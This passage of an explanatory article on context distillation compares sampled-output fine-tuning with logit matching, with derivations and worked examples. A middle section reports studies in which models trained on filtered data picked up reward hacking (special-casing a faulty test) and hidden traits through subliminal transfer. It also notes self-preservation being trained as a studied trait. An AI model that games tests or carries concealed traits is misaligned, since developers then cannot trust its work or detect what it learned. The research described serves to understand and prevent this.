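# Sampled-Output Fine-Tuning and Logit Matching for Context Distillation

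## What it means to distill a prompt into a model's weights

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. If the training works, a developer who puts the same long instructions at the start of every conversation can leave them out and keep the behaviour. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the technique under that name. The technique adapts knowledge distillation, an older method in which one network (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used the older method to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a small one. In context distillation, the teacher is usually a copy of the student, and Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) point out in *Learning by Distilling Context*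 that both start from the same weights. The student has something to learn because the teacher sees the prompt and the student does not.

A developer can pass the behaviour on in two main ways. One is to have the prompted model write answers and then train the unprompted model on them as if they were correct. The other is to train the unprompted model to match the prompted model's probabilities for every possible next word. Since 2025, a view has gained ground that this choice matters less than which model writes the training text.

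### Tokens, prompts and weights

A language model predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models of Askell and colleagues had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. The text before the token being predicted is called the prefix. Given a prefix, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the model's token distribution at that position. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the prefix and runs the model again. Developers can also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and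 lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens.

A prompt is text that a developer places before the user's input. A persona prompt describes a character, including its voice and history. A values prompt states principles of conduct, such as a constitution for an AI system. Both kinds change the model's input but not its weights, so their effect ends when the prompt is removed. A prompt also takes up some of the limited text the model can read at once and requires computation to process, although prompt caching (storing the model's internal computation on a fixed prompt) lets later requests skip most of that processing.

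Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on chosen examples, which raises the probability of the tokens in them. Often the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter. Either way, the effect persists regardless of the prefix. Context distillation uses fine-tuning to reproduce the effect of a prompt. Some researchers use the same name for other aims, such as teaching a model the facts in new documents. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), which has that aim, places the distillation of a fixed persona or constitution in a separate, older line of work.

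### Why training on the prompt's own text does something else

Askell and colleagues used a toy experiment to show that fine-tuning a model on a prompt, the obvious way to get it into the weights, does not make the model behave as if it had been given the prompt. When a model is given the numbers from 1 to 63 as a prompt, it assigns very high probability to 64 as the next item, then to 65, and so on. A model fine-tuned on that list does not put high probability on 64 when it has no prompt. If someone supplies the first few numbers of the continuation, it continues the pattern. With enough fine-tuning it becomes very confident about counting, but it still never learns that the text should open with 64.

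Prompting and fine-tuning on a prompt have different effects because they involve different probabilities. Prompting with C gives P(X | C), the probability of the later text X given that C came first. Fine-tuning on C changes P(X), the probability of text in general, and makes texts that resemble C more likely. If C is a list that starts at 1, for example, fine-tuning favors other lists that start at 1 over lists that start at 64. Similarly, a model with a description of a ship's cook in its prompt will tend to answer like a ship's cook, while a model fine-tuned on the description becomes more likely to write such descriptions.

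A single prompt is also a tiny dataset, and training heavily on it can damage the model's other abilities. The contrast between distillation and fine-tuning on the prompt is less stark outside the toy case. Askell and colleagues found that distillation lost much of its advantage once they also supplied a couple of example conversations at test time. This fits the counting experiment, where a few numbers were enough to start the pattern.

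### The procedure

Suppose the prompt describes a ship's cook and a user asks how to make tea. The basic form of context distillation then works as follows.

1. Choose the prompt and collect user inputs. These may come from an existing dataset, or a model may write them. The inputs matter because the student gets training only on the situations they lead to.
2. Run the prompted teacher. The developer freezes a copy of the model, gives it the prompt followed by a user input, and lets it generate a response. The developer stores the text alone, or the text together with the teacher's token distribution at each position.
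3. Train the student without the prompt. The student receives the user input and the response up to some position and predicts the next token. A loss function measures how far this prediction lies from what the teacher supplied, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. This happens at every position in the response.
4. Test the student, still without the prompt, against both the prompted teacher and the original unprompted model.

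A common measure for the last step is the gap recovered, which is the student's gain over the unprompted original model divided by the gain that model gets from the prompt. If the original model scores 50 on a test without the prompt and 80 with it, a student that scores 74 has recovered 24 of 30 points, or 80% of the gap. The measure's usefulness depends on the test. If the prompt barely changes the score, the denominator is small and the ratio means little.

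The teacher doesn't have to stay frozen. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a variant in which teacher and student share the same weights throughout training, and the only difference is that the teacher receives the prompt. By default, they use a separate teacher, which they say makes training more stable. Freezing the teacher also keeps the mathematics simple.

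### Target, writer and direction

Comparisons in this field often change more than one thing at a time. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), an early example from machine translation, compared "word-level" with "sequence-level" distillation. In the word-level version, the student matched the teacher's probabilities along translations from the original dataset. In the sequence-level version, it trained on the teacher's own translations, with each word as the only correct answer. If one version does better, the cause could be the text or the kind of answer the student learns from. Ten years later, Ye and colleagues tested their method, which uses the student's text and one form of the loss, against a baseline that uses the teacher's text and another form. It helps to separate three choices: the text the student trains on, the kind of answer it learns from, and the form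 of the loss.

**The target** is what the student should reproduce at a given position. In sampled-output fine-tuning, it is one token sampled from the teacher, and all other tokens count as fully wrong. In logit matching, it is the teacher's whole token distribution, which carries more information because it also ranks the alternatives. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

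The name "logit matching" is slightly imprecise, because a student can match the teacher's distribution perfectly with different logits. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Earlier work minimised the squared difference between the logits themselves, and Hinton and colleagues showed that distillation amounts to this at high temperatures if the logits are centred on zero.

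Some methods use more than one token but less than the full vocabulary. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens to save memory. Askell and colleagues kept 50 and pooled the rest into a fifty-first category. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Snell and colleagues instead approximated the distribution with 100 samples at each position.

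**The writer** is the model or person that produced the text on which the student and teacher make their predictions. It can be the prompted teacher, as in the steps above, or people, if the text comes from a corpus. It can also be the student, in which case the student answers without the prompt, the prompted teacher computes its distributions along that answer, and the student trains on them. Training is on-policy when the student writes the text during training and off-policy when the text comes from any other source. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses a strict definition that counts responses from an earlier version of the student as off-policy, even if the teacher scores them again.

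**The direction** concerns the measure of distance between two distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For distributions p and q over tokens v it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ].

KL(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q changes its value. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalises the student for producing tokens the teacher is unlikely to produce.

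Forward and reverse KL give different results when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimising forward KL gives a wide peak that covers both of the teacher's peaks and puts substantial probability on the region between them, where the teacher puts little, while minimising reverse KL gives a narrow peak that covers only one.

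The method in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) has separate settings for the fraction of training text that the student writes and for the divergence, which can be forward KL, reverse KL or a blend. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of logit matching with text written by the teacher and forward KL.

| Method | Target | Writer of the text | Direction |
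|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-output fine-tuning | One sampled token | Teacher | Forward, on average |
| Askell and colleagues | Top 50 tokens plus a remainder | Corpus | Forward |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Token distribution | Teacher | Forward |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Token distribution | Fixed dataset, student or a mixture | Any |
| Ye and colleagues | The student's top-k tokens | Student | Reverse |

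### Two losses with the same optimum

Let sₜ stand for the prefix at position t, made up of the user input and the response so far, and let c be the prompt. The teacher's distribution is p(v | c, sₜ) and the student's is q(v | sₜ). For a response whose tokens are y₁, y₂ and so on, drawn from the teacher, the loss for sampled-output fine-tuning is

L(sampled) = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | sₜ).

The loss for logit matching is

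L(matching) = Σₜ KL( p(· | c, sₜ) ‖ q(· | sₜ) ).

At any one position L(sampled) looks at a single token, and L(matching) runs over the whole vocabulary. Their averages are nevertheless closely related. The teacher draws token v with probability p(v), so the average sampled loss at a position is −Σᵥ p(v) log q(v), a quantity known as the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting Σᵥ p(v) log p(v) splits it in two:

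− Σᵥ p(v) log q(v) = − Σᵥ p(v) log p(v) + Σᵥ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ].

The first term on the right is the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out its distribution is. The second is the forward KL. The teacher is frozen, so changing the student's weights cannot change the entropy, and a student that minimises the average loss on the teacher's samples also minimises the forward KL. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) states the same equivalence for whole responses, where the loss for fine-tuning on sampled text equals the forward KL plus a constant.

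For example, suppose the answer about tea can start with only three tokens, "Aye", "Sure" and "First". The prompted teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The student, which has no prompt and has barely begun training, gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

| | "Aye" | "Sure" | "First" | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Student's probability | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
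| Loss if the teacher draws this token | 2.303 | 0.511 | 1.204 | |
| Contribution to the cross-entropy | 1.382 | 0.153 | 0.120 | 1.655 |
| Contribution to the teacher's entropy | 0.306 | 0.361 | 0.230 | 0.898 |
| Contribution to the forward KL | 1.075 | −0.208 | −0.110 | 0.757 |
| Contribution to the reverse KL | −0.179 | 0.416 | 0.330 | 0.566 |

The cross-entropy of 1.655 nats is the sum of the entropy, 0.898, and the forward KL, 0.757. Training can remove the KL, but the entropy remains even for a perfect student, so a fine-tuning loss well above zero does not by itself mean that the distillation has failed. The last two rows show what each direction of the KL penalises. Nearly all the forward KL comes from "Aye", which has a high probability under the teacher and a low one under the student. In the reverse KL, "Aye" contributes negatively, and the penalty comes from "Sure" and "First",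 to which the student assigns two and three times the teacher's probability, respectively.

The two methods also have the same gradient on average. For either loss, the gradient with respect to a token's logit is the student's probability minus the target probability. Logit matching gives −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three tokens, where a negative gradient means that training raises the logit. Sampled-output fine-tuning gives −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 if the sampled token is "Aye", and 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3 if it is "Sure". The average over all three possible tokens, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is again −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, though any single sample gives a noisy estimate of it.

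The result depends on unmodified sampling at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a student trained on those samples will converge on the sharper figures. Kim and Rush went further and trained on the best translation a search procedure could find. In their German–English experiment, the single translation from the simplest such search had on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Their student was learning to produce the teacher's most probable output rather than to copy its distribution.

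The sampled token must also come from the teacher. If the student trains on each next word of human-written text as the correct answer, the teacher plays no part and the student learns the corpus. Logit matching still works on such text because the teacher can supply a distribution after any prefix. One could also sample a new token from the teacher at each position of a human text, and the split into entropy and forward KL would still hold. Ordinary sampled-output fine-tuning, though, uses the stored response as both the text and the answers, so the choice of who writes the text also determines the targets.

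### From single tokens to whole responses

A developer wants a student whose complete responses resemble the teacher's. A language model gives every response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. We can therefore define the KL divergence between two models' distributions over complete responses. Computing it directly would require summing over every possible text, and there are infinitely many, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The chain rule provides a way to avoid this sum.

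Write P(y) and Q(y) for the probabilities that the prompted teacher and the student give to a whole response y. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so log [ P(y) / Q(y) ] is a sum of one log-ratio per position. The sequence-level KL is the average of that sum over responses drawn from P. Take the term for position t. It depends only on the response up to and including that token, so everything later averages out. What remains is an average over prefixes that the teacher wrote, and for each prefix an average over the teacher's next token, which is the token-level forward KL. Hence

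KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ (average over teacher-written prefixes sₜ) of KL( p(· | c, sₜ) ‖ q(· | sₜ) ).

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the proof in a few lines. The result means that the loss for logit matching on the teacher's text, though computed token by token, is an unbiased estimate of the distance between the two models' whole responses. The same is true of the loss for sampled-output fine-tuning, up to the constant entropy term. Some implementations divide the loss by the length of the response, which gives short responses extra weight and makes the equality approximate.

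The proof draws both the next token and the prefix from the teacher's distribution, so it fails if something other than the teacher writes the prefix. The tea example shows this when extended by one token. Suppose the forward KL at the second position is 0 after "Aye", 1 nat after "Sure" and 2 nats after "First". On the teacher's text, the average for that position is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.5 nats. Adding the 0.757 from the first position gives a sequence-level forward KL of 1.257. On the student's text, the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the second position contributes 1.2 and the total is 1.957. This total is still a valid penalty, and it reaches zero if the student comes to agree with the teacher after every prefix, but it is not the KL between the two models' responses in either direction. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for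 RL*, make the general point that token losses of this mixed kind do not give the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. Text from a corpus has the same problem, because the weights come from neither model.

This matters most while the student is imperfect, as it always is in practice. The loss determines which errors training fixes first, and the weight of each error depends on whether the teacher or the student generated the text. In the example, the mistake after "First" has a weight of 0.1 on the teacher's text and 0.3 on the student's.

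The chain rule also works on the student's text if the KL direction is reversed. Reverse KL is KL(student || teacher), so token-level reverse KLs along student-generated prefixes add up to the sequence-level reverse KL. Ye and colleagues chose this pairing, except that they divide by length and use top-k tokens. Tang and Munos point out that changing the student's weights alters both its next-token predictions and the prefixes it will reach later. The usual implementation treats the prefixes as fixed, so it computes only part of the gradient. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem because a frozen teacher's responses don't depend on the student's weights.

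## The case for training on sampled text

Sampled-output fine-tuning requires only the prompted teacher's text. On average, it moves the student towards the same optimum as logit matching. Text is also easier to obtain and train on, and it can be edited.

### Text is easier to get than logits

To match a teacher's distribution, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities for every token. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface often return just the text, or the text with the probabilities of a few top tokens. The text alone is enough for fine-tuning. Researchers have used OpenAI's interface to pass traits from prompted GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models to students using only sampled text, even though, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes, OpenAI does not disclose how the interface fine-tunes a model.

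Logit matching is also harder when the teacher and student have different vocabularies. One model may treat "garbage" as a single token while the other splits it in two. Their token positions then don't line up, and their distributions cover different sets of tokens, so the KL divergence between them is undefined without some method of translating between the two. Training on sampled text avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer splits the text into its own tokens.

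Training on sampled text also requires simpler software. Standard fine-tuning programs accept pairs of inputs and responses and apply the cross-entropy loss. Logit matching needs a different loss, and either a teacher that runs during training or a large file of stored probabilities.

These advantages are smaller in the usual form of context distillation. If the teacher is a copy of the student and the developer has the weights, the logits are available and the vocabularies match. Training without logits is most useful to a developer who wants a different, hosted model as the teacher, but text from a different model has its own drawbacks.

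### A recipe from start to finish

The AI company Thinking Machines publishes a recipe called *Prompt Distillation* for users of Tinker, its fine-tuning service. The recipe follows the basic procedure for context distillation and keeps only the teacher's text. Its example uses one model as both teacher and student, though the recipe says that the two "need not be identical".

Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 406* shows each step in a small version. The task is to name the language of a sentence. The prompt is about 245 words long and gives thirteen labels with rules for choosing among them. For example, Greek script means Greek, letters specific to Turkish point to Turkish, and English is the default for Latin script when nothing points strongly to another language. The teacher, a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, labels twelve sentences, each in a different language. It runs at temperature 0, so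 it always gives its most probable answer. It gets ten right, but labels the Turkish sentence English and the Urdu sentence Arabic.

The script then pairs each sentence with the teacher's label, mistakes included, and leaves out the rules. Each example has five tokens for the student to learn, for a total of sixty. Ten training steps on a LoRA adapter reduce the summed loss from 89 to 0.03. On twelve new sentences, without the prompt, the student again gets ten right and mislabels the Turkish and Urdu ones.

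The tutorial concludes that the student copies the teacher and "can't exceed it". The Turkish example suggests that the student can also do worse. The training sentence, "Ve Anne, evdeyim dedi", contains no letters specific to Turkish, so the default to English may explain the teacher's error. The test sentence contains several, including ğ and ı, so the prompt's rules would point to Turkish. The student still answered English, perhaps because its only Turkish example had that label. This is a guess, because the tutorial does not run the teacher on the test sentences. It also gives no score for the unprompted model, so readers can't calculate how much of the gap the student recovered. The twelve examples are only a demonstration, and the full recipe uses 2,100 sentences and four passes through them.

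### Choosing and rewriting the text

Logit matching against a fixed teacher has the same ceiling, because its loss reaches zero when the student's predictions match the teacher's. A developer who trains on text can raise the ceiling by changing the text before training.

In the tea example, the prompted teacher's probabilities for "Aye", "Sure" and "First" were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the developer dislikes "Sure" and discards every answer that starts with it. About 86% of the remaining answers start with "Aye" and 14% with "First", and fine-tuning moves the student towards those proportions. If the developer instead matches logits on the same remaining answers, the target for the first token is still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because filtering changes which prefixes the student trains on but not the teacher's probabilities after each prefix.

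Drawing several samples per question makes it more likely that at least one will pass the filter. If the teacher answers a question acceptably 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent samples is acceptable is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. The student can then train on a good answer to nearly every such question.

Rewriting goes further, because it can produce answers the teacher would rarely give at the first attempt. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used it to train a model on a short list of principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, the user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then added an instruction to criticise the answer, and the model wrote that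 hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then instructed it to rewrite the answer, and it advised against the idea.

Bai and colleagues collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 such prompts, drawing at random from 16 principles each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the user's request followed directly by a revised answer. They left the principles, the criticism and the first draft out of the training text, so this stage is a form of context distillation in which the removed context includes the whole correction process. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in two of the helpful model's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary requests.

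Crowdworkers found the resulting model more harmless but less helpful than the helpful model that had written its training text. A separate scoring model also rated the revisions more harmless and less helpful with each round. The first revision removed most of the harmful content. For large models, including a written criticism made little difference compared with asking only for a rewrite.

So a student can exceed its teacher's first draft on the quality that the editing targets. Bai and colleagues did not show that the student surpassed the teacher's final revisions, and nothing in the training suggests that it would. The gain comes from the extra computation used on each answer before training.

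### What passes through a filter

Filtering does not remove the prompt's effects where the filter does not test for them. If the prompted teacher gives a response y probability P(y), and A is the set of responses that pass the filter, then the training text follows the distribution P(y) / P(A) for responses in A and zero for all others. Dividing by P(A) does not change the relative odds of any two accepted responses, so if the prompt made one twice as common as the other, it is still twice as common in the filtered data.

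*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) showed how strong the surviving effects can be in an experiment with code. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which the researchers counted as a hack. With a system prompt that encouraged hacking, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones without hacks, used another model to help remove any hacks that remained, and checked the data by hand. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 146 honest solutions, without the system prompt.

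The student hacked significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in place during training, the hack rate fell. Training on the honest solutions was therefore harmful only when the prompt that had produced them was removed.

The data partly explains this. The filter judged only the code in each response, but the responses also contained the model's reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, wrote that it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one response, it noted that a test expected 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, and considered working around the error, but then wrote a correct function. A student trained on these responses but not the prompt learns to mention the tests without being asked.

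Other models picked up the tendency from the same text, which suggests that much of it was in content any model could read. GPT-4o hacked more after training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini started with high hack rates and hacked less than before, but still more than they did after training with the prompt left in. The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* has no test on the code alone, so it is hard to say how much filtering the reasoning would have helped.

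Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a more extreme case, because a reader can find no sign of the trait in the text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues short lists of numbers. The researchers discard every completion that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. A student fine-tuned on the rest, without the prompt, often names the owl as its favourite animal.

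Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model, as they normally do in context distillation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. The researchers found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect as one such vector, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's text gives the student a similar vector. When they kept the prompt but cancelled the vector while the teacher wrote, the text passed on almost none of the trait. The vector also alters which numbers the teacher chooses, in a way that depends on how that model represents concepts. A student with the same weights can therefore predict the numbers better by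 acquiring the vector, while a different model usually cannot.

The condition is looser than it first seemed, since Feng and colleagues obtained weak transfer between different base models. They also discuss a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a judge model removes even subtle signs of the preference. The bias still reaches other models in this variant, probably because some readable traces remain. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tried to name the hidden topic by comparing the meaning of such filtered answers with that of clean ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, they scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the text and 0.46 when they did not.

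How much of a trait transfers to the student depends on the training settings. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. When they tuned the learning rate for each adapter size, transfer fell steadily as the adapter grew. Nief and colleagues had instead reported that transfer peaks at middling sizes, and had called it an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues also induced transfer in large adapters by penalising big changes to the weights. Distilling a prompt with a small adapter therefore creates the conditions that most favour transfer.

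The trait can also be hard to detect afterwards. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student was fine-tuned under Qwen's default system prompt. It mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when that prompt was present and in 13% when it was absent, compared with 9% for the original model. A developer who tested only without the default prompt would have seen a rise of just four percentage points.

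A teacher's style can also remain in the text after filtering. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compares records of AI agents at work, some from a biased teacher and some from the base model. After a filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's output, simple word counts could still separate the two sets perfectly. The biased teacher's plans were 9 to 14 words long, while the base model's were about 65. The actions in the filtered set were milder than the base model's, so a student that copied only those actions should have become more cautious.

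Filtering is useful when a behaviour is easy to recognise, because a filter can remove whole responses that show it. But it cannot remove a habit of reasoning or style that runs through the responses it accepts. This is often harmless in context distillation, because the developer wants the prompt's influence. It becomes a problem when the prompt also has an effect the developer does not want. For example, if a ship's cook persona makes the model pleasant to talk to but contemptuous of passengers, deleting the openly contemptuous answers may leave some contempt in the remaining answers.

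Changing the prompt and sampling again is the safer remedy. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up to the coding experiment, applies the same mechanism in the opposite direction. The model writes text under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on that text as if it had been written under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. Afterwards, the model misbehaves less.

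A developer who knows the prompt can also filter individual tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures how much more likely each token is under a biased prompt than under neutral ones. In a typical response, five tokens account for about 70% of the total difference. In earlier experiments, leaving such tokens out of the loss weakened the transfer.

Training on sampled text can limit the transfer of unwanted traits. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained students on identical number sequences, using either the sampled tokens or the teacher's full distributions as targets. The full distributions passed on the teacher's hidden trait far more completely. Sampling noise hides part of what a developer might want to keep out, but also part of what the developer wants the student to learn.

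### Text from another model

Another objection is that fine-tuning on a different model's text can make the student less capable. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3.5-4B to show a trait, either concern for animal welfare or self-preservation. GPT-4.1 wrote the training responses, and then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B rewrote them. Compared with students trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites, those trained on Qwen's kept more of their ability on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but showed the trait less strongly. Using text from a stronger model therefore did not prevent the loss of ability. *Hint Tuning* (2026) similarly found that, for reasoning, models trained on their own worked solutions did markedly better than models trained on those of DeepSeek-R1, a more capable model.

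Students trained on another model's replies to everyday requests mostly keep their scores on multiple-choice questions that need a one-token answer, but some do much worse on competition mathematics, where the answer depends on a long chain of steps. This loss also appears with strong teachers, so imitating a weak teacher cannot explain it. A likelier cause is that the student adopts the other model's way of reasoning, which it has never practised. A little further training on text that the student wrote before the fine-tuning usually recovers most of the lost performance, even when that text has nothing to do with mathematics. The student therefore seems to still have the ability but to have trouble using it in an unfamiliar style.

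This account also explains why context distillation is less exposed to this damage when the teacher is a copy of the student. A prompt changes what the model talks about and the voice it uses, but the weights that produce the reasoning are the same. When models write answers under an instruction to talk like a pirate and then train on those answers without the instruction, they lose little or nothing on most tests, except for an instruction-following test that penalises pirate talk. The student would never write such text unprompted, so distance from its usual output cannot fully explain the damage. Training on lists of random numbers from another model also does less damage than training on ordinary chat, even though the numbers are harder for the student to predict.

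The objection therefore applies most when developers choose the method mainly because it needs only text. A developer who samples from a hosted model because its logits are hidden, or because its vocabulary differs, is training on another model's text and risks the loss. However, the transfer of traits that readers can't detect in the text is weaker in this case, since it works best between models with a common starting point. One compromise is to let the student write all the candidate answers under the prompt and use the stronger model only to choose among them. The student then benefits from the stronger model's judgement while learning from text in its own style of reasoning.

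## The case for matching token probabilities

Sampled-output fine-tuning keeps one token per position and discards the probabilities the teacher computed for all the others. The argument for logit matching is that training on the teacher's probabilities gives the student the same target with less noise, so the student needs less training or ends up closer to that target.

### Less noise for the same target

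In the tea example, the two losses have the same gradient on average, but under sampled-output fine-tuning the gradient at each step depends on which token the teacher samples. The table shows the gradients on the three logits at the start of training and for a student whose probabilities already match the teacher's.

| | Chance of this draw | Gradient at the start | Gradient once the student agrees |
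|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher draws "Aye" | 0.6 | −0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | −0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Teacher draws "Sure" | 0.3 | 0.1, −0.4, 0.3 | 0.6, −0.7, 0.1 |
| Teacher draws "First" | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.7 | 0.6, 0.3, −0.9 |
| Average over draws | | −0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Logit matching | | −0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The total variance measures how far a single draw strays from the average. It is the mean squared distance between the gradient from one draw and the average gradient, and for a sampled token it equals

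1 − Σᵥ p(v)² = 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54.

The average gradient at the start has a squared length of 0.38, so one draw contains more noise than signal. Logit matching computes the average directly, and its variance at this position is zero.

The formula contains the teacher's probabilities but not the student's, so the noise stays at 0.54 however good the student becomes, while the signal shrinks as the student improves. If training has brought the student to 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11, the average gradient is −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, with a squared length of 0.0006. It would then take about 900 draws at this one prefix to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Real training needs fewer draws per prefix because a batch averages over thousands of positions that share the same weights, but the last small corrections still take the most samples to learn.

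Hinton and colleagues wrote that when the teacher is uncertain, the gradient varies much less between training cases if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of single labels, which allows a higher learning rate. *Recurrent Neural Network Training with Dark Knowledge Transfer* (2015) adds that this variance approaches zero as the student learns to match the teacher, but not when the student trains on single labels, even after training has converged. Snell and colleagues gave "noisy gradients" as a reason not to fine-tune on sampled tokens in context distillation.

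Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, worked out what the noise costs. They compared a student that trains on the true probabilities of each label with one that trains on single labels drawn from them. Both losses have the same minimum. Write θₜ for the student's weights after t steps, θ* for the best weights, α for the learning rate and μ for a constant that describes how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. With the true probabilities,

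E‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − αμ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖².

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero. The standard bound for single labels has a second term, proportional to α/μ times the gradient noise at the optimum. More steps at the same learning rate do not reduce this term, so the student gets close to the best weights and then fluctuates around them. In a synthetic experiment, all of Morad and colleagues' students approached the minimum equally fast, but only the one trained on true probabilities reached it exactly. At a fixed learning rate, the advantage therefore appeared late in training. A developer can also shrink the second term by lowering the learning rate during training, which is common practice.

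This result assumes that the teacher's probabilities are correct. In ordinary distillation they are only estimates, and their errors bring back some noise. The assumption fits context distillation better, because the teacher's distribution is by definition what the student is meant to reproduce. The proof also assumes that the student can match the target exactly for every input, which may not be true of a model with a small LoRA adapter and no prompt.

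In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) studied students that cannot match their teacher because they have fewer parameters. They used generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Training on the teacher's predictions led to the same final weights as training on the raw labels. The error of the student's averaged weights fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps either way, but the constant was smaller with the teacher's predictions. The difference comes from the variance of the labels. Some noise remains under distillation because the student's best fit still misses the teacher on individual inputs. With a perfect fit, this noise would also vanish, in line with Morad and colleagues' bound. Xie and colleagues conclude that distillation makes optimisation faster but does not lead to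 a better model.

They also found that the gain is negligible when the labels are nearly deterministic. This matters for language because the next token is often nearly certain, as it is after "put the kettle". If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, the variance of a sampled gradient is 0.04 instead of 0.54, and the sample is almost as good as the distribution. So logit matching should help most where several tokens are plausible, such as at the first word of an answer or at an adjective. Those are probably also the places where a persona shows most.

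### When the dataset is fixed

So far we have assumed that each sampled token is a fresh draw. In practice, a developer usually samples a set of answers once and trains on it, often for several passes. This changes the optimum of the sampled-token loss but not that of the logit-matching loss.

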